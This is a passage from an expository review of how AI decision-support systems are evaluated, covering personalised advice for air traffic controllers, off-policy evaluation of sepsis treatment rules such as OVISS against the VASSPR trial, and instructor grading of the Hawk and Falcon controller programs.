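Personal advice did better than optimised advice in one of four cases and worse in another. In Sweden A, controllers rated the two about equally, but they changed the proposed separation more when the advice was optimised.

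The personal advice in Italy may not have closely matched what each controller would have done, which would weaken the Italian result as evidence against personalisation. In Italy A, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own choices than the personal advice. In all three cases with a clear difference in agreement, controllers agreed most with the kinds of advice they rated as most like their own.

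This suggests that familiarity matters even when a model's label doesn't reliably show how familiar its proposals are. But controllers gave both ratings during the same pause, and someone who likes a proposal may be more inclined to say they would have done the same.

Controllers' preferred separation may explain some of the pattern. The researchers split each country's controllers into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the target of the optimised advice. In Italy B, with the most detailed display, the closer half accepted the advice more readily. Their median change to the proposed separation was zero, compared with 2.57 miles for the other half. In Sweden B, both halves reduced the separation, the closer half by 1.05 miles and the other half by 3.24.

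These comparisons involve only seven or nine people in each half. There were also 84 possible comparisons across the measures, displays and situations, so about four would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers report eleven, ten of them in the expected direction. Personalising separation is therefore promising, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

### Explanations that lower agreement

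MAHALO's simplest display showed only the proposed heading. The second added the diagram of blocked headings, and the most detailed also had a written explanation that included the target separation. The researchers expected controllers to respond better as the detail increased. They found no overall effect, and controllers tended to respond less well with more detail.

In Italy B, more detail raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised advice. Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra detail helped controllers compare the target separation with the one they preferred. A controller who likes to leave 10 miles between aircraft may accept a turn that looks plausible, then object on learning that it aims for 7.

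Lower agreement with an assistant's advice can be a good result. As CORDIS points out in its summary of the project, a clear explanation of poor advice should make operators less willing to accept that advice. Developers who judge explanations only by how much they raise acceptance will favour persuasive explanations over informative ones.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the MAHALO team's guidelines (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), reports the greatest benefit from highly personalised advice with little explanation. It concludes that explanation is unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing. But it treats advice that conforms to the controller's own approach as "the right thing" and nonconforming advice as "strange". This assumes that the controller is right, although a controller would also accept, without explanation, advice that follows their own bad habit.

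For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries about an imagined assistant that proposes a solution in heavy traffic. All eight said they would accept a proposal that matched their own assessment, and seven said they would not need it explained. If they disagreed with the proposal, they were more likely to reject it than accept it.

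Only half of the controllers wanted an explanation in that situation. One saw no need for an explanation after rejecting a proposal, while another thought one could completely change the decision. Suggestions included a "Why?" button that would give a short reason or highlight the relevant aircraft. Controllers were much keener on explanations after the event, and all eight wanted them for writing reports.

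Fennedy and colleagues also describe two earlier studies in which controllers preferred a display with no explanation. In another study, controllers complained that the explanations cited factors irrelevant to operations. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) used workshops with expert controllers to work out what to delegate, when control should change hands and which explanations to show. Their proposed display gives only brief reasons. In interviews and workshops, controllers describe what they think they need, which may differ from what they use when a conflict is minutes away.

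### How strong the case for personalisation is

Westin and colleagues' results on personalisation in MAHALO are mixed. CORDIS describes the effects as "not in a uniform direction", which is closer to the evidence than Westin and colleagues' conclusion that MAHALO has demonstrated that personalisation makes advice more acceptable and easier to work with.

Cocchioni and colleagues also rely on MUFASA, where familiar advice had a clearer advantage. But MUFASA compared a controller's own solutions with a colleague's, not with optimised ones. Cocchioni and colleagues say that group advice has no added benefit for acceptance or agreement, although controllers in Sweden B agreed with it more than with optimised advice.

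In a more cautious guideline, they recommend that designers build the assistant mainly to find the best solution rather than to copy the operator. The assistant should then adjust that solution to the operator's preferences where appropriate and explain any remaining difference.

There is some evidence that controllers will accept a compromise between their own style and efficiency. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes an experiment by Guleria and colleagues with three kinds of advice. One matched the controller's usual style, another minimised travel time, and the third was a compromise. The program generated solutions between the first two, scored each for similarity and efficiency, and chose the one with the highest weighted total as the compromise. Controllers liked the advice in their usual style most, with the compromise close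 behind, and accepted the fastest solution less often.

### Acceptance times improvement

These experiments measured acceptance and agreement more closely than whether the advice led to better decisions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, provide a simple way to connect the two. In their model, an operator follows each proposal with probability θ and otherwise acts as usual. For a single decision, let V be the value of the proposed action and V₀ the value of what the operator would have done. The average benefit of the advice is then

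θ × (V − V₀).

Advice that copies the operator's choice helps only by catching the occasional lapse, because otherwise V equals V₀. Advice that the operator always rejects has no benefit, because θ is 0.

By this measure, the acceptance gap in MUFASA is a weak argument for copying. If each of the colleagues' solutions had saved a mile of flying, accepting 56.6% of them would have saved an average of 0.57 miles per conflict. The replays would have saved nothing, even though controllers accepted more of them.

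The running example shows how a compromise can do best. The controller's habitual manoeuvre, H, adds 3 miles of flying, and the shorter manoeuvre, O, adds 1. Suppose a third manoeuvre adds 2 miles and all three are safe. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| Proposal | Miles saved compared with H | Accepted | Average saving per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Compromise | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
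| O | 2 | 35% | 0.7 |

H would rank first in a trial that measured only acceptance, and O would rank first in a simulation where every proposal took effect. When a controller decides whether to act on a proposal, the compromise saves the most, but O would be better if its acceptance rose above 40%.

Operators can also accept part of a proposal. When Swedish controllers kept an advised turn but reduced its separation, the final manoeuvre lay between the assistant's plan and their own. Counting it as an acceptance or a rejection would exaggerate or ignore the assistant's influence, respectively.

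Companies have tried adjusting advice so that people are more likely to follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. In the study, researchers changed the recommendations that workers seemed likely to overrule, which reduced overruling by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

### When acceptance does harm

The calculation changes when some of the advice is bad. Suppose O's advice is sound in 90 of 100 conflicts and saves 2 miles each time. In the other 10, a pilot is slow to turn and the controller has to intervene urgently, which specialists consider as bad as 20 extra miles of flying.

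| Controller's behaviour | Accepts O when it is sound | Accepts O when it is unsound | Average saving per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each proposal | 35% | 5% | 0.53 |
| Accepts almost everything | 90% | 90% | −0.18 |

The careful controller gains 0.9 × 0.35 × 2 = 0.63 miles from sound advice and loses 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.10 from unsound advice. The controller who accepts almost everything gains 1.62 miles and loses 1.80, so the assistant does more harm than good. An explanation that made the second controller as careful as the first would reduce acceptance from 90% to 32% and make the assistant useful.

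Participants in these experiments showed signs of accepting advice indiscriminately. MUFASA's controllers accepted more advice when they were busy, and two participants in the follow-up accepted advice they disagreed with. The *Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* warns that systems designed for high acceptance could encourage too much trust, a problem that air traffic researchers have not widely considered. Personalisation could make this problem worse, because advice in a controller's own style may seem sound even when it is not.

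Overriding advice can be right or wrong. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6% overall. But their changes helped with products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool may have had too little sales history.

### When the operator has to carry on

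Many conflicts take more than one instruction to resolve. The assistant's first proposal can be excellent if the controller also follows its later ones, but poor if the controller goes back to working in their own way.

An ordinary optimiser scores an action by r + γV*(s′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows and V*(s′) is the value of continuing as well as possible. If the operator will instead follow their usual policy, the relevant score is r + γV₀(s′), where V₀(s′) is the value of continuing under that policy. The two scores can rank actions differently.

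Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give an example with two decisions. The operator's usual plan is worth 0.50. The assistant recommends a plan with a different first step, which is worth 0.55 if the operator follows both steps. If the operator takes the assistant's first step and then the usual second step, the total is −0.45.

| Chance of following each proposal | Average value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
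| 50% | 0.275 |
| 80% | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

The optimal plan therefore does worse than no advice unless the operator follows more than 95% of the proposals. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any rate of following advice between 0 and 100%, this loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the task. They propose optimising the advice for the rate at which the operator is expected to follow it. In this example, the best advice is then the operator's usual plan, unless the operator follows almost all the proposals.

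Following only some of the advice can also help. If the operator's usual second step works very well after the new first step, following half of the proposals gives an average of 0.775, which is better than either complete plan. Rejections are random in the basic model, but real operators may reject the proposals that do not fit how they intend to continue.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that pairs a strong chess program with Maia, a weaker program that imitates amateur players. Before each of the team's moves, a coin toss decides which partner plays, and neither can consult the other. The strong program therefore has to leave Maia positions it can handle.

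The researchers compared their programs with Leela, a much stronger conventional chess program, with each paired with Maia. Their best program considers who might play each of the next two moves and uses a model of each player to choose the move with the best average prospects. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, where 50% would be an even result. Against Leela alone in ordinary chess, the program scored only 14%.

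Its own moves reduced its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But its partner's moves lost an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, which more than made up for the difference. Being weak was not enough, because replacing the strong partner with another copy of Maia produced a losing team.

Some of the advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which has no counterpart in air traffic control. This is even clearer in a second version of the game, which resembles advice more closely because the strong partner names the type of piece to move and Maia chooses the move. The best program in that version scored 60%, but its choices made its own partner play slightly worse, and its advantage seems to have come from causing the other team to make mistakes.

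The method also needs a reasonable model of the partner. Hamade and colleagues paired their best coin-toss program with models of 23 individual players. The program planned its moves using only a general model of players with similar ratings. It won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23 partners, but its median score fell to 53.3%. Another of their programs, trained alongside Maia, lost its advantage when its partner was an equally weak program with a very different style. All the partners were programs, so the study does not show how people would perform.

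The equivalent for an air traffic assistant is to propose a turn that still works if the controller finishes the manoeuvre in their usual way. MAHALO's advice did not always fit the controllers' usual methods, because it tried to resolve each conflict by turning one aircraft, while some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. CORDIS warns that such advice can push an operator towards one way of solving the problem.

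In both MUFASA and MAHALO, each short run centred on a single planned conflict and one proposal for resolving it. Neither experiment measured what happens when a controller accepts the first step of an assistant's longer plan and then continues without it.

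## Evaluating disagreement from past records

Developers can test an air traffic assistant in a simulator without harming anyone. Intensive care has no simulator that reliably shows which patients would have lived under different treatment, and no responsible hospital would let an untested program choose drugs. Developers therefore use the records of past patients, whose treatment was chosen by doctors. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how well a different policy would have done.

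### Reweighting the doctors' decisions

The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the assistant would have chosen. In a hypothetical example, doctors decide twice whether to give a patient a drug. At each decision, they give it 25% of the time, and the assistant would give it 75% of the time.

Let s₁ and s₂ describe the patient at the two decisions, and let a₁ and a₂ be the choices. Under the doctors' policy π₀, the probability of a patient's whole history is

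p(s₁) π₀(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) π₀(a₂ | s₂) p(outcome | s₂, a₂).

Under the assistant's policy π, only the two π₀ terms change. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels every term about how the patient responds, so nobody needs a model of the disease. What remains is the weight

ρ = [π(a₁ | s₁)/π₀(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂)/π₀(a₂ | s₂)].

Averaging ρ times the reward over the doctors' patients then gives the average reward under the assistant. A patient who received the drug twice has a weight of ρ = (0.75/0.25)² = 9. The weight is 3 × 1/3 = 1 for a patient who received one dose and (1/3)² = 1/9 for a patient who received none.

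| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug twice | 10 | 8 | 9 | 90 | 72 |
| Drug once | 60 | 42 | 1 | 60 | 42 |
| No drug | 90 | 54 | 1/9 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 160 | 104 | | 160 | 120 |

The doctors' survival rate is 104/160 = 65%, and the estimate for the assistant is 120/160 = 75%.

Here the weights happen to add up to the number of patients, but in real records they seldom do. If 20 patients had received the drug twice and 80 not at all, with the same survival rates, dividing by 160 would give an impossible survival rate of 120%. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

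V = Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the total reward for patient i. This gives 77%.

The correction biases estimates from small samples towards the doctors' own performance. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is what happened to that patient under the doctor's care. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, accept this bias because it disappears as records accumulate and because the estimates vary less. The method also requires analysts to estimate the doctors' probabilities with a copy of the doctors' policy. If the copy put the chance of giving the drug at 20% instead of 25%, the weight for two doses would rise from 9 to 14.

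### Why bold proposals have the weakest evidence

In the table, 10 of the 160 patients supply more than half the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σρ)²/Σρ², is a common measure of how much evidence remains. It equals the number of patients when all the weights are the same and shrinks when a few of them dominate.

| Assistant's chance of giving the drug at each decision | Estimated survival | Effective sample size | Rough 95% margin of error |
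|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, like the doctors | 65% | 160 | ±7 points |
| 50% | 70% | 90 | ±9 points |
| 75% | 75% | 29 | ±16 points |
| 100% | 80% | 10 | ±25 points |

The assistant that always gives the drug has the highest estimated survival but the least evidence for it, because only ten patients received the treatment it recommends. If two more of them had died, the estimate would have fallen to 60%, below the doctors' rate.

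Longer treatment makes this worse, because the weights multiply at every decision. Suppose an assistant always gives one definite answer and agrees with the doctors on 95% of hourly decisions, independently each hour. Over five days, it would match the complete treatment of only about one patient in 470. Where doctors never took the recommended action, the records contain no evidence about it, so some developers restrict the assistant to actions that doctors took at least a minimum number of times.

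### When the record omits the reason

Reweighting also assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose 100 of 200 patients look gravely ill at the bedside, but nobody records this. A drug reduces their risk of death from 60% to 50%. Of the other 100, 10% die with or without it. Doctors give the drug to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others.

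Of the 100 treated patients, 42 die, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated. An analyst who has only the record would estimate that an assistant that never gives the drug would raise survival from 69% to 80%. Such an assistant would actually lower survival to 65%, because the doctors' apparent mistakes were informed choices. A larger record would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

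Statisticians call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment also affects the outcome. It is a serious problem in research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure that sepsis causes with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. For septic shock, the severe form, they normally start with norepinephrine and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin.

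Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, found that 53.8% of patients who received vasopressin early died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone. But the vasopressin group had already needed more than twice as much norepinephrine. After adjustment for 24 recorded characteristics, the gap shrank to 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7.8 points fewer deaths to 5.5 points more.

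Past records omit some of the reasons for experts' decisions. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained programs that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them about 40% of the time on average, and much less in the last ten hours. Several training methods produced the same disagreement. The researchers did not conclude that the doctors were wrong, because families often decide with the doctor to stop extraordinary treatment, and the training data did not include those decisions.

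### The AI Clinician

The best-known early system of this kind was the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommended doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, and its developers estimated from records that its choices were better on average than doctors'.

Drudi and colleagues rebuilt it from 20,496 intensive-care stays. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and treatments into 25 dose combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program could not use changes that appeared fewer than five times in the record. The researchers trained 250 versions of each design and evaluated them by weighted importance sampling.

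| Policy | Highest average score among 250 versions |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 53.3 |
| Random doses | 82.6 |
| Rebuilt AI Clinician | 90.4 |
| Never give fluids or vasopressors | 92.9 |

According to these scores, doctors would do better to choose doses at random, and better still to withhold both treatments from everyone. Never treating probably scores well because its score comes mainly from patients who were well enough not to need treatment. Picking the highest of 250 noisy estimates also favours those that are high by chance. For most of the AI designs, the typical lower 95% bound was below zero.

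Drudi and colleagues conclude that cardiovascular measurements are especially valuable, because a version of the AI Clinician that used only six of these measurements scored 97.3. But the same test ranked giving no treatment above the full AI Clinician, so it is a poor way to judge which version is best.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A more careful study examined a narrower decision, when to add vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine alone is not enough, typically when the norepinephrine dose is 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but this range comes from experience, not trials. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to derive a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The study tested the rule on 628 other patients from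 the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the program received 14 measurements and chose whether to start vasopressin. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critique on a website that reviews intensive-care research, lists the parts of the reward:

- −20 points if the patient died
- +1 for each hour survived
- +3 if the organ-failure score fell over the next six hours
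- +1 if lactate, a sign of poor circulation, fell over the next six hours
- +1 if low blood pressure recovered to at least 65 mmHg over the next four hours
- +1 if the norepinephrine dose fell over the next four hours

The rule recommended vasopressin for far more of the external patients than had received it.

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
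| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median organ-failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that the rule's reward was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. The rule also did better on each part of the reward evaluated separately, including mortality. For the 628 Californian patients, however, the difference was 15 points and the interval ran from −48 to 129.

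To compare deaths directly, the researchers then recorded whether the doctor's action matched the rule in each hour, and reweighted patients to account for recorded differences in their condition. Care that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that ratio would correspond to a risk of about 35%. The odds of needing a kidney machine were also lower (odds ratio 0.47), but the odds of needing a ventilator did not change.

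The doctors' choices matched the rule less often than these intervals might suggest. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the rule specified.

### How well the result survived its checks

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their result in more ways than most studies of this kind, and several of the checks weakened it.

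| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | No significant benefit |
| Decisions every two hours instead of every hour | No significant benefit |
| Discount factor γ of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Hospital characteristics added, Pennsylvania records only | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |

A real effect of the drug should not depend on whether an analyst divides the day into one-hour or two-hour steps, although longer steps blur the timing. The result for equal weights is harder to interpret. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that equal weighting makes death count for even less, and recommend the opposite test, in which the smaller rewards can never outweigh death.

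The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio R above 1, or its inverse if the ratio is below 1, it is

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

When deaths are common, analysts often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, here √0.81 = 0.9. Then R is 1/0.9 = 1.11 and E is 1.46, as the study reports. A hidden factor linked to both matching care and survival by a ratio of about 1.46 could account for the result. For the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, E is 1.27. Prompt antibiotics and early removal of the source of infection are plausible hidden factors, and the model had data on neither. Murray and colleagues conclude that fairly small unrecorded differences could matter.

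The researchers also ran falsification tests, which look for effects that should not exist. Matching the rule should not affect whether a patient dies in an odd- or even-numbered hour, and the odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). The other test replaced the rule with one that always starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins, and gave an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither result was significant, but both intervals are wide enough to include a bias as large as the benefit reported for the rule. The second test is also an odd choice because starting at two hours might actually help if early vasopressin saves lives.

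### The clinical objections

Much of the criticism concerns the reward. The Bottom Line calculates that a patient who leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, because the 20-point penalty for death reduces 44 to 24. It also objects that the program counts some improvements repeatedly, because each hour's reward includes changes over the next several hours. One lasting fall in the organ-failure score could earn 3 points in each of six successive hours, or 18 in all, which nearly cancels the penalty for death.

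The points for reducing norepinephrine may be a particular problem. Vasopressin is known to raise blood pressure, so doctors who start it can usually give less norepinephrine. The rule can therefore earn those points even if the patient is no more likely to survive, which may be part of the reason it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients.

Another objection is that doctors may base decisions on an ultrasound scan of the heart or on how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip, and the program had neither result. The training method could also choose, without penalty, actions that no doctor had taken in a similar situation. The Bottom Line adds that the study does not report how accurately its model of the doctors' policy predicted their choices, or how many extreme weights the researchers had to cut back.

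The rule did better than three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7. Murray and colleagues consider these weak comparisons because they start the drug so late, and suggest a threshold of 0.25 instead. They also find the benefit surprisingly large, given that earlier trials of vasopressin-like drugs together show a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). Results from a subgroup in one of those trials, however, suggested that vasopressin helps patients with milder shock, so the OVISS result is not implausible.

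### Agreement with doctors as a measure

Some studies also report how often a program agrees with doctors. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, trained a program to choose among five dose ranges of steroids for sepsis. It matched the doctors' choice on 59% of patient days. But the doctors gave no steroids on 52% of those days, so a program that never prescribed any would have agreed with them almost as often.

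Even a much higher agreement rate would be weak evidence of quality. Suppose doctors make the right choice in 80 cases out of 100. An assistant that is always right agrees with them in 80 cases. So does an assistant that copies all 20 of their mistakes and adds 20 of its own, although it is right in only 60. To agree in all 100 cases, an assistant would have to copy every mistake. Scoring by agreement therefore penalises a system meant to improve on practice whenever it corrects a doctor's mistake.

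Comparing death rates between care that matched the program and care that didn't seems to avoid this problem. In the steroid study, mortality was 22.4% on days when the doctors' choices matched the program's and 28.3% when they differed. But the published breakdown doesn't fit these totals, because mortality on matching days is higher than 22.4% both when the program withheld steroids and when it recommended them. Doctors also tend to reserve steroids for sicker patients, which Bologheanu and colleagues expected to bias their program towards withholding them.

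Care can also look beneficial when it matches a rule quite different from OVISS. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25. At least half of the OVISS rule's recommendations came below that dose. When doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% of patients died, compared with 52.6% when they did not. In most departures from the protocol, patients reached 0.25 but did not receive vasopressin, so the result is only weak evidence against starting early. De Nadal warns that confounding may explain the difference in deaths. Doctors may depart from any sensible protocol most often when a patient is unusual or very ill, and then following almost any such protocol will appear to save lives.

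Measuring agreement is still useful for finding faults. If a program disagrees with doctors mainly about patients close to death, its developers should check whether the data include decisions to stop treatment. A sudden fall in agreement at one hospital may come from a change of units in its records. When the gap is as large as the one between 87% and 31%, analysts should review individual cases. A gap that large is also a sign that few patients received the treatment being evaluated.

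### What a randomised trial can settle

*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review from May 2026, cited OVISS in support of starting vasopressin earlier. Results from a large trial, VASSPR, followed in October. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) had described its design in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. The trial compared starting vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with waiting until they reached 0.4. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho each began with a randomly chosen threshold and switched to the other every month.

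HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports on 3,959 patients. Within 28 days, 31.8% died under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, a difference that was not significant. The median doses before vasopressin were 0.14 and 0.34, a slightly wider gap than the one between the OVISS rule and doctors. Europa Press' *Sepsis* reports that recovery was also similar, with slightly more heart-related shock in the lower-threshold group.

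VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, which chooses a time for each patient instead of applying one threshold. A modest benefit of earlier treatment also remains possible, because the 95% interval would run from about 4 percentage points fewer deaths to 2 more if the two groups were equal in size and differences between hospitals were ignored. Doctors could also ignore the threshold, which would dilute any effect. Among the patients it was most likely to affect, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. But the trial makes it much less likely that simply starting earlier saves as many lives as the OVISS odds ratio suggested.

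The same thing has happened with a related question, whether to start vasopressors before patients have received all their fluids. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that two large trials found no survival benefit, while studies of records contradicted each other. The review attributes this to differences in how ill the patients were and wide differences in what the studies counted as an early start and as complete fluid treatment.

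Randomisation prevents confounding because chance decides which strategy applies, so the groups differ only by luck in bedside appearance, speed of antibiotics, families' wishes and anything else the record omits. Peltan and colleagues also planned to analyse every patient under the strategy in force when the patient entered the trial, whatever treatment they later received. Grouping patients by the treatment they received would reintroduce confounding, because doctors choose when to depart from the threshold.

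A trial could randomise whether doctors see an assistant's advice. This would measure the effect of the advice as doctors use it, including when they reject it, whereas importance sampling estimates what would happen if they always followed it. To test whether the OVISS rule is worth its complexity, a trial would also need a group treated by a simple threshold such as 0.25. The Cleveland Clinic is testing some of the methods such a trial would need. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a pilot study of 300 patients, still recruiting in March 2026, in which prompts in the hospital's record system randomise patients to early or standard vasopressin.

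Such trials need many patients. Peltan and colleagues calculated that 2,050 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. If an assistant disagrees with doctors about dozens of decisions, each with a smaller effect, no one can test most of those disagreements this way.

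## Evaluating the assistant with expert assessors and simulators

Trainee air traffic controllers take exams on a simulator while an instructor watches how they handle the traffic. A program can take the same exams without putting anyone at risk. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tested two programs on the first course that NATS gives its trainees. Carvell and colleagues published the results in 2026.

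### The exam

The human course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in an invented sector called Medway. Instructors grade trainees on six competencies. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers set aside communication and human factors, such as resilience after mistakes, and kept the other four:

- **Safety:** keeping aircraft apart, and trying to ensure that they stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions
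- **Controlling:** giving accurate and timely turns, climbs and descents
- **Planning:** spotting conflicts early and allowing for later traffic
- **Coordination:** handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and level

Programs could practise on the training exercises but not on the exam exercises. An exam consisted of three 30-minute runs. For each run, an instructor wrote a report and graded every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. One small error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

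The researchers replayed trainees' recorded instructions in their own simulator to check that the traffic behaved as it does at the college. In the three exam exercises, the average horizontal error was less than 0.3 nautical miles. The programs had an easier task than trainees in some ways. Agreements with neighbouring sectors were already in place, and the simulator accepts several instructions at once, so a program never has to wait for a free radio frequency.

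### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk is a decision tree. Its developers based the rules on interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments on its practice runs. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten their paths and the time they spend below cruising level.

Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints and altitudes. Its algorithm generates random variations of a plan, then concentrates the next variations around those that score best. It searches for the most efficient plan that is safe and gets every aircraft to its agreed exit.

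Hawk applies what experts say they do, while Falcon searches for whatever scores best on its designers' criteria. The pair roughly matches the choice between copying and optimising, although neither program learned a policy from data. Both controlled the traffic themselves instead of advising a controller.

### Whether instructors agree

Grades are of little use if they depend on who gives them, so the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs. The set mixed recorded runs by human trainees with runs by the programs.

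Spearman's rho measures how similarly two instructors rank the same runs, from 1 for the same order to 0 for no relation. The average was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The two figures are not separate pieces of evidence. For m instructors who rank every run without ties, the average rho is

(mW − 1)/(m − 1),

which gives 0.58 for seven instructors and a W of 0.64.

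Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so the instructors were responding to something in the runs. But 0.59 is only moderate agreement. If the scores followed a bell curve, two instructors would rank about seven in ten pairs of runs in the same order.

The instructors graded the programs as consistently as they graded the trainees, but their grades could still have been unfair. If all seven disliked an unfamiliar manoeuvre, they would agree on a low grade for it whether or not it worked.

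### The grades

| Exam | Competencies graded satisfactory | Competencies graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning and controlling | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. In January, Hawk missed exit levels three times, once by enough to involve two other sectors.

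In the individual January runs, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling because instructors recognised its techniques. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over "ordered and repeatable behaviours". Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe this as a common problem with optimisers. Controllers expect standard traffic flows and tidy headings, so a route that meets every mathematical constraint can still look erratic to them, and it may be hard to express in standard radio phrases.

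Computing speed also affected the grades. In CANSO's interview *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one program, which he does not name, planned so that it could keep up with the exam. The program then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon attributes the failure to processing power rather than the program's method, so a faster version might have earned a better grade under the same criteria.

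### Failing on safety without losing separation

The assessors reported no loss of separation for either program, but they graded both unsatisfactory on safety. Falcon had not ensured safety in several situations. Hawk had given one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times.

An invented example shows the difference between keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart. An aircraft at 26,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000 and will cross the path of another cruising at 30,000. A cautious controller clears it to 29,000 feet and lets it continue climbing once the two have passed. A bolder controller clears it straight to 34,000, intending to turn it behind the other aircraft two minutes later. If all goes well, both plans keep the aircraft apart, and the bolder one gets the climbing aircraft to its cruising level sooner. But if the radio fails before the turn, only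 the cautious plan is safe.

A reward that counts losses of separation and time below cruising level favours the bold plan, but an instructor marks it down. Falcon may be particularly prone to such plans because it works out several instructions together, and the series can be safe only if each one arrives on time.

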